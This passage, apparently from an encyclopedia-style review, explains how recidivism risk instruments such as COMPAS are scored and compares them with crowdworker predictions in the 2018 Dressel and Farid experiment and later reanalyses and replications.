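# Lay judgment and algorithmic risk scores in experiments on predicting reoffending

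## Risk scores, reoffending records and how accuracy is measured

A risk assessment instrument is a checklist or statistical model that uses facts about a person, such as age, past arrests and sometimes employment or drug use, to estimate their risk of offending or missing a court date. The resulting number or category is the person's risk score. Courts in the United States and several other countries give these scores to judges and parole boards, who still make the final decision. Since 2018, researchers have run experiments on how well people without criminal justice training predict reoffending (recidivism), how they compare with the instruments, and how seeing a risk score first affects their predictions. The results depend heavily on which instrument the researchers chose, which records they used to mark a prediction right or wrong, and which measure of accuracy they reported.

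### The instruments

Courts and parole boards use risk scores at three main points in a criminal case. Before trial, a score can inform a judge's decision to release or detain the defendant. At sentencing, it can bear on the choice between prison and a community sentence, on the length of the sentence and on conditions such as electronic tagging. Later, a parole board may consult a score when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Scores appeal partly because they are quick to use. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that more than 10 million people a year enter American jails after an arrest, and that a judge usually has a few minutes for the first decision on release. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues,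 2021) reports that researchers had developed over 400 instruments by 2010, and that 88% of American pretrial detention agencies had adopted one by 2009.

One of three instruments that recur in the experiments is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022), it uses answers to 137 questions that defendants are asked after arrest. These include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, violence and failure to appear in court. Equivant labels scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High".

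The developers of COMPAS started from an older instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). An assessor rates ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, employment and substance use, and the ratings add up to a total score. Probation services and sentencing courts in many countries use the LSI-R. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is only for decisions on release before trial. It uses nine factors, such as age and past convictions, to produce three separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest.

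Most of these instruments are simple sums, although news coverage often presents them as artificial intelligence. In these additive models, each factor raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other factors are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the field in *Man and Machine* and concluded that most deployed instruments rest on old actuarial statistics, not machine learning. The PSA's weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can score a case easily. The COMPAS model for general recidivism is also linear, and its developers fitted it to data from 2002. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania parole board. They also found mixed evidence that such methods predict crime any better, perhaps because a short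 list of facts about age and record contains few complicated patterns.

### The Broward County file

The 2018 experiment and several of its successors took their cases from one public dataset, released by the American newsroom ProPublica. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains how the reporters built the dataset.

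The reporters filed a public records request with the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS there in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to county court records up to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted as recidivism a new criminal offence within two years that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a hearing. Removing people with less than two years of information left 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,251 (45%) had a new arrest.

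That 45% is too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people without a new arrest if their follow-up was shorter than two years, but kept people with a new arrest however short their follow-up was, so the file holds too many reoffenders. According to Northpointe's reply to the investigation, the file also lacks several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses, so nobody can rebuild the full COMPAS input from it.

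Even with clean record-keeping, the outcome in the Broward file would be rearrest, not reoffending, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The file counts a burglar who is never caught as someone who did not reoffend, and an innocent person who is arrested as a reoffender. The same behaviour also leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. This distorts the inputs as well, because a criminal history is largely a record of earlier arrests. An instrument can therefore look accurate partly because the same policing shaped both its inputs and the outcome it predicts. Desmarais and colleagues, who favour the instruments, concede that official records are biased and recommend also testing against convictions, filed charges and self-reports.

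Using arrests to measure reoffending matters a little less when comparing people with an algorithm, because both are scored against the same flawed records. It can still affect the comparison, since participants may be predicting whether a man will offend again, while the instrument's developers fitted their model to the slightly different question of whether police would arrest him.

### Measures of accuracy

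In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, police rearrest 100 within two years. The base rate, the share of the group that reoffends, is 10%. An instrument flags 240 defendants as high risk, made up of 60 of the 100 reoffenders and 180 of the 900 others.

Classification accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants reoffend. An instrument that flags 60 of them and leaves 720 of the other 900 unflagged is right 780 times, an accuracy of 78%. Predicting "no" for every defendant is right 900 times, an accuracy of 90%, even though it identifies no reoffenders and doesn't rank defendants by risk. Real base rates can be lower than the 10% in this example. Desmarais and colleagues report that typically 3% or less of people released before trial are rearrested for a violent crime.

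The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the instrument flagged as high risk, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it missed, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Lowering the cut-off for "high risk" reduces the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. Statistics cannot determine where to set the cut-off, because that depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a preventable crime.

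The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a measure that needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The invented group contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The instrument flags only the reoffender in 43,200 of them (60 × 720) and only the non-reoffender in 7,200 (40 × 180). The remaining 39,600 pairs are ties and count half. The AUC is therefore (43,200 + 19,800) / 90,000 = 0.70. For the forecaster who always answers "no", every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, the value for guessing.

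The AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked, so an instrument can have a good AUC and still misstate everyone's risk. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example, 25% of the flagged people reoffend (60 of 240) and about 5% of the rest (40 of 760). An instrument that states those two figures is perfectly calibrated. One that states 50% and 10.5% ranks people identically but doubles everyone's stated risk. The legal article *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* cites an instrument with six risk groups, whose recidivism rates range from around 5% to around 30%, and argues that without such figures a judge can hardly decide what level of risk justifies detention.

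The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of people, pᵢ is the probability stated for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person reoffends and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, although some experiments pay participants based on one minus the squared gap, where higher is better. The measures give the following results for the invented group, with a flat "no" treated as a stated probability of zero.

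| Forecast for the 1,000 | Classification accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 10% for everyone | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Instrument, calibrated (25% and 5%) | 78% | 20% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.083 |
| Instrument, risks doubled (50% and 10.5%) | 78% | 20% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.100 |

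Doubling the predicted risks eliminates the instrument's entire advantage over predicting that no one will reoffend. The Brier scores are also close together, because when few people reoffend, real differences in skill appear only in the second or third decimal place.

### COMPAS by these measures

ProPublica treated any COMPAS score above "Low" as a prediction of recidivism. By that measure, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of the 7,214 defendants in the two-year file, a classification accuracy of 65%. Its false positive rate was 32% and its false negative rate 37%. Predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. ProPublica's headline figure, that COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly 61% of the time, is the positive predictive value, or the share of people with a medium or high score who were arrested again (2,035 of 3,317). Only the 65% is directly comparable with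 a participant's share of correct answers.

The charge of bias rested on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Among people who did have one, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe answered that a fair instrument is one whose positive predictive value is equal across groups, as Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, recounts, and here the values were close, at 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants. Both sides had their numbers right. The definitions tie the quantities together:

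False positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

The base rate of reoffending in the file was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, an imperfect instrument with equal positive predictive value (PPV) for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The same constraint applies to lay participants who judge the same defendants, so a racial gap in their errors is not enough to show prejudice.

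### How well deployed instruments rank people

COMPAS was middling at ranking defendants by risk in Broward. ProPublica calculated its concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for the time until a new arrest, as 0.64 for the three risk bands and 0.66 for the ten-point score. Northpointe's own earlier study had reported 0.68. The PSA does about as well in Fulton County, Georgia, where Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an American organisation that works on pretrial release, reports AUCs of 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for both new arrests and new violent arrests.

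Systematic reviews have found similar AUCs for most deployed instruments. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) restricted its main analysis to studies of more than 500 people by researchers who had no part in developing the instrument. AUCs in that analysis ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, with a pooled value of 0.64.

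Reviews differ more in how they describe accuracy than in the figures they report. Desmarais and colleagues called their results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues called theirs "poor to moderate". There is no agreed scale for these labels, and Fazel and colleagues declined to use one. In their review, small studies and studies by an instrument's own developers tended to report higher AUCs, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies carried a high risk of bias. Only two of the review's 36 studies reported calibration. Both concerned the Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending, which predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were in one study and 1.3 times as many in the other. Accuracy also tends to drop when an agency uses an instrument built for another place with different laws and a different population. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial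 Risk Assessment* calls this "predictive shrinkage".

### Statistical prediction against clinical judgment

An AUC of 0.65 leaves a lot of room for error, but the usual alternative was human judgment, which psychologists had distrusted for decades. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared a mechanical rule with a clinician's informal judgment. The rule did about as well or better in all but one. John Monahan reviewed the five studies of violence prediction available in 1981 and estimated that when clinicians predicted that someone would be violent, they were right at most a third of the time. Meta-analyses by Grove and colleagues in 2000 and by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006 pooled comparisons across many kinds of clinical prediction, and in both, statistical methods were more accurate overall.

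Neither review found that statistical methods were far more accurate than clinicians. Ægisdóttir and colleagues described the evidence for statistical methods as "not overwhelming", and the gap narrowed when clinicians knew the base rate. The studies of offending were also weaker than their reputation suggested. Viljoen and colleagues located 46 studies of unaided judgment used in the earlier reviews, and rated 41 of them at high risk of bias. Only 12 of the 46 compared an instrument with unaided judgment on the same people. In 19, the researchers inferred the judgment from a legal decision, so a recommendation for release counted as a prediction of low risk, although a board can have other reasons to release someone.

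Better evidence has since supported the old conclusion that risk assessment tools predict reoffending more accurately than unstructured judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that compared the two directly, with a total of 45,673 risk judgments. The tools were more accurate for violent offences, sexual offences and offending of any kind, even after accounting for risk of bias.

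In 2018, researchers expected that trained professionals with interviews and case files would usually predict reoffending no better than a formula, and often worse. Nothing in the existing research suggested that untrained online workers, given a few lines about each defendant, would predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

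## Crowdworkers against COMPAS: the 2018 experiment and its reanalyses

Julia Dressel was a computer science student at Dartmouth College when she came across ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. She thought the argument about bias assumed that an algorithm predicts reoffending better than a person does, and she had trouble finding research that had checked. The last published comparison that she and her professor, Hany Farid, could find was a Canadian study from 1984, according to Motherboard's *Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey* (2018), so they ran their own. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and that a formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS.

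### How the experiment worked

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's two-year file and split them into 20 sets of 50. For each set they recruited 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 400 workers judged one set, so every defendant received 20 predictions, for a total of 20,000. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reuses these predictions to compare people with generative AI.

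The worker read a short vignette giving seven facts about each defendant: sex, age, the current charge, whether that charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, the number of adult convictions, and the numbers of juvenile felony and juvenile misdemeanour charges. A line underneath explained the charge. The worker then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" After every answer, the worker learned whether it was right and saw a running accuracy score, according to Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* Dressel and Farid also included three questions with obvious answers, such as whether California has a nickname just after stating the nickname, and discarded the data of anyone who got one wrong.

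Workers earned $1 for the 50 predictions, plus a $5 bonus if more than 65% were right. A second group of workers judged the same 1,000 defendants from descriptions that also stated each defendant's race.

For COMPAS, a score above "Low" again counted as a yes. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) puts the base rate among these defendants at 48%. Always answering "no" would therefore have been right about 52% of the time, which is the baseline for all the accuracy figures that follow.

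### One worker and twenty workers

The experiment produced two figures for human accuracy, and news coverage often conflated them. The average worker who did not see the defendant's race was right about 62% of the time. Dressel and Farid also took the majority answer of the 20 workers who judged each defendant, which was right for 67.0% of defendants. COMPAS was right for 65.2%, making it about 3 percentage points more accurate than the average worker and about 2 points less accurate than the group.

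Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the raw answers and found that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. The median was 64%, or 32 of 50 cases, one fewer than the bonus required. Bansak takes the spread as a warning against relying on any one person's judgment. Much of it is probably luck, though, and the top scores are not evidence that some workers were unusually skilled. If every worker had had the same underlying accuracy of 62%, scores on 50 cases would still have had a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of 400 workers would have been expected to score a little over 80%.

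A majority vote helps because some mistakes are private. One worker misreads an age, another has a pet theory about drug charges, a third is tired by the fortieth vignette, and the other workers outvote them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give the two standard conditions for this to work: individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. For three people who are each right with probability p and who err independently, the majority is right with probability

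p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.62 that is about 68%. With 20 independent workers it would be about 86%, if a coin toss settled ties.

The actual crowd of 20 reached 67%, slightly less than a majority vote of three independent workers would have. The workers' errors must therefore have been heavily correlated. All 20 read the same seven facts about each defendant, so they tended to make the same mistakes. For example, nearly everyone would consider a 22-year-old man with six convictions a bad risk, and if police did not arrest him again, the majority vote would be wrong too.

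The crowd and COMPAS also made the same prediction for 69.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). This figure and the two accuracy figures are enough to calculate how often both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right.

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 20 workers right | 507 | 163 |
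| Majority of 20 workers wrong | 145 | 185 |

The crowd and COMPAS disagreed on 308 defendants, of whom the crowd was right about 163 and COMPAS about 145. Tossing a coin for each defendant would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time, so the data give no reason to rank the crowd above COMPAS. These disagreements also raise the question of whether some combination of people and COMPAS could predict better than either alone, which *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) examined using the same crowdworkers' answers.

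A judge decides on bail alone, without 19 colleagues to outvote a lapse of attention, so the relevant figure is the individual workers' 62% accuracy. That was three points below COMPAS, or about 30 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid found the difference statistically significant, although they described the workers as "just barely" less accurate. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues remark in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the difference probably matters to the people whose liberty is at stake.

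The 67% figure is relevant to a different question, which is how much the software is worth as a product. Twenty workers, each paid a dollar to assess 50 defendants, cost 40 cents per defendant before bonuses. A county that pays for COMPAS might reasonably want to know that a cheap online poll would have sorted its defendants about as well. Farid made much the same point to reporters, saying that courts should consider the result when deciding how much weight to give a score.

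Neither number measures how well judges predict, because the experiment included no judges. Sam Corbett-Davies, then a doctoral student at Stanford who worked on bail algorithms, told Motherboard that judges see far more than a vignette shows, including a defendant's demeanour and tattoos. He said most of this extra information is useless for prediction but can introduce bias. If he is right, a crowdworker given seven well-chosen facts could predict reoffending better than a judge who sees much more.

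### Error rates for Black and white defendants

The workers in the main condition did not know anyone's race, yet their errors differed by race in the same direction as those of COMPAS. Wired's *Crime-Predicting Algorithms May Not Fare Much Better Than Untrained Humans* (2018) gives false positive rates for the majority vote of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. For COMPAS on the same sample, the rate for Black defendants was close to 40%, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the rates for individual workers, which are higher than those of the majority vote. The next table compares the individual rates with ProPublica's figures for COMPAS on the full file.

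| | False positives, Black defendants | False positives, white defendants | False negatives, Black defendants | False negatives, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers, race not stated | 46.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 42.7% |
| COMPAS, full Broward file | 45% | 23% | 28% | 48% |

The workers' majority vote was slightly less likely than COMPAS to wrongly flag a Black defendant, but the typical individual worker was not. Pooling judgments removed some false alarms for both groups, and more for Black defendants, who had more to begin with.

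Predictions can show a racial gap even when the people making them don't know the defendant's race. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel attributes this to criminal records. Black Americans are more likely to have prior convictions, so anyone who predicts from convictions will rate Black defendants as riskier on average and will wrongly flag more of the Black defendants who are never arrested again. She sees this as technology reinforcing an existing inequality. Holsinger and colleagues see it as a result of the same arithmetic that ties COMPAS's error rates to the two groups' base rates. The two views are compatible because the arithmetic takes the arrest records as given.

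Stating the defendant's race made almost no difference to the pooled results. Accuracy was 66.5% with race and 67.0% without, and the overall false positive rates were 32.4% and 32.3%. Mallari and colleagues doubted that race has so little influence on human judgment in general, and suspected that a word in a paragraph is a weak cue. Stating race in the text also made little difference in their own experiment. New workers judged the same 1,000 defendants without feedback, and predicted reoffending in 55.1% of cases when the text gave race and 54.7% when it did not.

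### Age and prior convictions

Dressel and Farid also built prediction models of their own. The simplest was a linear predictor with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions. Such a model computes

score = a × age + b × prior convictions + c

and predicts reoffending when the score is above zero. The data determine the three constants, and here a comes out negative and b positive: risk falls with age and rises with each conviction. This formula was right about 66% of the time, level with COMPAS.

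More complex models predicted reoffending little or no better than simple ones. Dressel and Farid tried more complicated algorithms, but none improved on their two-input version, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The year before, a team led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University had found that a short set of rules based on age, sex and prior convictions predicted as well as COMPAS. In Bansak's models, which used all seven facts in the vignettes, age and prior record mattered most, followed by the charge. A flexible machine-learning method classified defendants only about one point better than a plain logistic regression.

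The two-input formula also helps explain the workers' performance. Most people already believe that a young man with a long record is more likely to get into trouble than a middle-aged man with none. If age and criminal record account for most of what can be predicted from the file, then an attentive person reading a vignette has nearly all the useful information and knows roughly how it bears on risk.

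### What Dressel and Farid inferred

Dressel and Farid wrote that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction." Dressel said that courts should question the entire use of such instruments, and the Dartmouth announcement cited an earlier review in which eight of nine programs had failed to make accurate predictions. People, COMPAS and several statistical models were all around 65% accurate, so Farid suspected that nobody can use historical data to predict a person's behaviour two years ahead much better than that.

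The experiment supports part of this argument well. In Broward County, COMPAS sorted defendants no better than a formula simple enough to calculate by hand, so a court paying for a proprietary system can reasonably ask what it gets for the money.

The experiment cannot establish that there is a ceiling on predictive accuracy. All the forecasters relied mainly on age and criminal record, and all were scored against the same arrest records from one county, so they could have reached the same limit because they shared the same inputs. Bansak notes that the outcome may be inherently hard to predict, or researchers may not have collected the variables that matter, and the Broward data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

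Treating 65% accuracy as failure is also a problem, because even a forecaster who knew every defendant's exact risk might do no better. Suppose half of all defendants have a 65% risk of reoffending and the other half have a 35% risk. The forecaster would predict "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, and would be right 65% of the time. Nobody could do better, yet the forecaster would still give the court useful information, since the first group reoffends at almost twice the rate of the second. Low accuracy on yes-or-no questions is to be expected when most people's risks are far from both 0 and 100%.

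### The vendor's reply and the practitioners' rejoinder

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, answered within days. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* made three points, the first about the inputs. Dressel and Farid had written that COMPAS uses 137 features, which supplied much of the drama, since people given seven facts had matched its accuracy. equivant replied that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment. Outsiders could not check this because the model is proprietary. If the company was right, the workers had slightly more facts than COMPAS did. Dressel and Farid answered that the number of inputs didn't matter, since the accuracy was the same either way. They were right about the comparison itself, but the correction makes the equal accuracy much less surprising.

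equivant's second objection was that the two-input model had probably learned from and been tested on the same data, which inflates apparent accuracy (overfitting). This is a real danger for models with many adjustable parts. A model with three constants, fitted to thousands of people, has very little room to overfit. Bansak's reanalysis gives a direct check on a larger model: he fitted a seven-input logistic regression to the other 6,214 defendants, tested it on 1,000 it had never seen, and still got accuracies between 65% and 70%. A better version of the complaint would have been that any model fitted in Broward has a home advantage over an instrument developed elsewhere on older data. That is true, and it would apply to any county that built its own formula too.

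Finally, equivant argued that virtually equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS meets the accepted standard for such tools, an AUC of 0.70. It added that a crowd is itself a strong competitor because it pools many judgments, as some machine-learning methods pool many models. The comparison with pooling is fair, and equivant could have strengthened it by citing the single worker's 62% accuracy. But the 0.70 standard does not help its case much because, as Dressel and Farid pointed out, the crowd's AUC was 0.71.

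Holsinger and colleagues published a longer critique in *Federal Probation* in September 2018. Several of them worked at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and they stated that they had no ties to COMPAS or its maker. Their title accurately summarizes the two comparisons, in which the algorithm beat humans and equalled a group of 20. They complained that Dressel and Farid had ignored decades of research comparing instruments with human judgment.

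They argued mainly that the design had "loaded the deck" for the workers. Real case files mix the useful facts with family histories, victim statements, employment records and much else, while the vignettes contained almost nothing except established predictors of reoffending. Giving people a short list of relevant facts is known to improve their judgment, so by this reasoning the workers were not really unaided. The feedback was a second advantage. Judges rarely find out whether the people they release reoffend, but each worker was told the outcome after each of 50 predictions, and could learn from this which facts mattered and that about half of the defendants reoffended.

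Both objections are plausible, but neither can be tested on the 2018 answers, because every worker read the short vignette and received feedback. Lin and colleagues later varied both the vignette and the feedback.

Holsinger and colleagues had two further, weaker suspicions. The task advertisement used the title "Predicting Crime" and the keywords "criminal justice", so it may have attracted people who knew the field, and Dressel and Farid never asked about the workers' backgrounds. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the workers were laypeople, but it would take many such people to shift an average over 400 workers. Holsinger and colleagues also thought the $5 bonus might have led workers to look up the predictors of recidivism. Perhaps a few did, but at least half the workers missed the bonus.

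### Bansak's reanalysis

Kirk Bansak, a political scientist then at Stanford, objected instead that Dressel and Farid had mostly counted right and wrong answers, while a risk score normally informs a decision as a probability or something close to one. He wanted to know how the workers compared with COMPAS on that basis.

The workers had answered only yes or no, so Bansak took the share of the 20 workers who predicted reoffending as the crowd's probability. If 15 of 20 said yes, the probability was 75%. He compared these shares with the predictions of two models that used the same seven facts, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees (a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees). To see how much the results depended on which defendants were picked, he repeated the models' test 1,000 times, each time picking 1,000 defendants at random and fitting the models to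 the rest. The ranges in the table contain 95% of the models' results.

| Forecast | Classification accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share of 20 workers, race not stated | 67.0% | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Logistic regression | 65.0–70.3% | 0.694–0.751 | 0.203–0.222 |
| Boosted trees | 65.7–71.0% | 0.705–0.764 | 0.196–0.217 |

On the first two measures, the crowd falls within the models' ranges. Bansak also ran a second comparison that kept the 1,000 defendants the workers had judged and varied only the data used to fit the models. The models' AUCs then ranged from 0.730 to 0.748, above the crowd's 0.709. The models therefore ranked those defendants somewhat better, but this method does not account for the chance that the crowd would have compared better on a different 1,000. Bansak calls this part of the evidence limited and perhaps inconclusive.

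Although the crowd ranked defendants nearly as well as the models did, its Brier score of 0.240 was worse than the models' entire range under either method. Predicting the base rate of 48% for every defendant gives a Brier score of 0.250. The crowd improved on that by 0.010, and the models by roughly 0.03 to 0.05.

The cause is overconfidence. Vote shares bunched near the extremes, with many defendants getting almost 20 yeses or almost none, while the models seldom gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%. In a group of defendants whose true risk is 70%, each is more likely than not to reoffend, so a sensible worker says yes to all of them. If all 20 workers do this, the vote share is 100%. These verdicts are right 70% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible with yes-or-no answers, but treating the vote share as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for a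 prediction of 70%.

In this example nobody is overconfident. A worker who thinks the risk is 55% and one who thinks it is 95% give the same answer, so the vote count doesn't record the difference. The vote share measures how far people agree about which side of 50% a defendant is on. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, found that the relation between the size of a majority and its chance of being right took many different forms across nine subject areas. So there is no general way to convert a vote of 15 out of 20 into a probability.

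This matters to a court because 50% is rarely the right threshold. A county might release people below one level of risk, supervise those in the middle and detain only those above, say, 80%. It might set a lower threshold for detention where the feared offence is violent. Officials with calibrated probabilities, unlike those with only vote shares, can debate these thresholds knowing roughly how many needless detentions and new crimes to expect from each. The defendants in the example above have a 70% risk and should be supervised under the county's rule, but a unanimous crowd would put them in jail. The county could reduce false positives by requiring more votes for detention, such as 18 out of 20, but it wouldn't know what level of risk 18 votes represented until it had checked against past cases.

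The obvious reply to Bansak is that the crowd's vote shares could be corrected against past cases. Statisticians routinely rescale a badly calibrated score using how often people with each score actually reoffended. Given how well the crowd ranked defendants, this would probably close a good part of the gap in Brier scores. Bansak is less sure. Rescaling works poorly when the ranking is unreliable, and in his plots some groups of defendants with higher vote shares reoffended less often than groups with lower ones. The pattern was stronger when workers had seen the defendants' race. He grants that small numbers may explain some of this.

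Bansak also grants that Dressel and Farid never offered the vote shares as probabilities and made no claim about calibration. His result concerns probabilities derived afterward from yes-or-no answers, and it does not show how well the same people would have done if asked for a percentage. He compared the crowd with models he had fitted to local data, not with COMPAS, and says he means neither to refute nor to support the criticism of COMPAS. He objects to generalizing from one commercial product to "the entire effort", since two ordinary models, given only the facts in the vignettes, produced far better probabilities than the crowd's votes did.

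## Replications that changed the task

Holsinger and colleagues had complained that the 2018 experiment helped the workers by giving them a short list of relevant facts and the right answer after every prediction. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and Sharad Goel of Stanford and Jennifer Skeem of Berkeley tested both complaints. They also tested whether people predict poorly when the outcome is rare. Almost half the Broward defendants had a new arrest, but many of the outcomes that worry courts are much rarer. Lin and colleagues expected people to do badly with rare outcomes because psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who know a base rate often ignore it.

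"The limits of human predictions of recidivism" (2020) reports an experiment with 645 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, who made 50 predictions each, 32,250 in all. Two of the four tasks used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants as Dressel and Farid's 2018 study. The other two used people whom officials had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a risk assessment tool.

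| Group | People | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 1,000 | Any new arrest | 48% | Short |
| Broward County | 1,000 | New violent arrest | 11% | Short |
| Under supervision, a midwestern state | 311 | Any new arrest | 29% | Short or enriched |
| On probation, a southwestern state | 1,954 | Reincarceration | 9% | Short or enriched |

Short vignettes gave age, sex and number of past arrests, and the Broward ones also gave the current charge. Enriched vignettes gave age and sex, then one sentence on each of the ten areas that the LSI-R covers, in random order. One such sentence described a person who "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work". Participants were randomly assigned to receive outcome feedback or not and, in the two LSI-R groups, to read either short or enriched vignettes. All participants repeatedly saw the group's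 base rate.

In this replication, participants estimated the probability of arrest. They picked one of six bands, from "almost certainly NOT arrested" (1 to 16%) to "almost certainly arrested" (84 to 99%), and then one of five values within it. The scale left out 50% so that the researchers could also read every answer as a yes or a no. Participants earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $5 based on the Brier score, which gives people a reason to state the probability they believe. The 2018 bonus depended only on the number of correct answers.

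### The original task again

The 2018 result replicated under the original conditions. The table gives classification accuracy for the two Broward tasks. Lin and colleagues fitted the logistic regression to the 6,214 defendants outside the sample, using the facts in the vignettes.

| Task | "No" for everyone | Participants, no feedback | Participants, feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
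| Any new arrest | 52% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| New violent arrest | 89% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

In the first row, participants who received feedback scored about two points higher than those who did not. Their score counts only the last ten of their 50 answers, so the two-point gain came after 40 rounds of correction.

Other experiments on the same defendants suggest that feedback may improve accuracy by less than two points. Mallari and colleagues first repeated the 2018 experiment with feedback, and individual workers were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% in the original data. They then ran the task without feedback, and new workers were right 62.5% of the time. In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2022) compared feedback with a plain version of the task and several other designs in two experiments, with 949 and 910 participants.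 Feedback did not significantly improve accuracy in either, though participants judged only 32 defendants in the first and 20 in the second, which left less time to learn. Median accuracy stayed below 60% under every design.

Duan and colleagues also tried to make people think harder. Some participants had to look for facts that supported the opposite answer, some had to rate an imaginary defendant who differed only in race, and some had to spend at least 15 more seconds on the case before answering again. None of these tasks clearly improved accuracy.

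The objection about feedback is mostly wrong for the 2018 task. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still call the 2018 workers' good performance a likely artefact of feedback, and report that people did considerably worse in studies without it. This is right for violent arrest, but when predicting any new arrest in Broward, people without feedback came within about three points of COMPAS in both Lin's experiment and Mallari's.

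### Predicting a rare outcome

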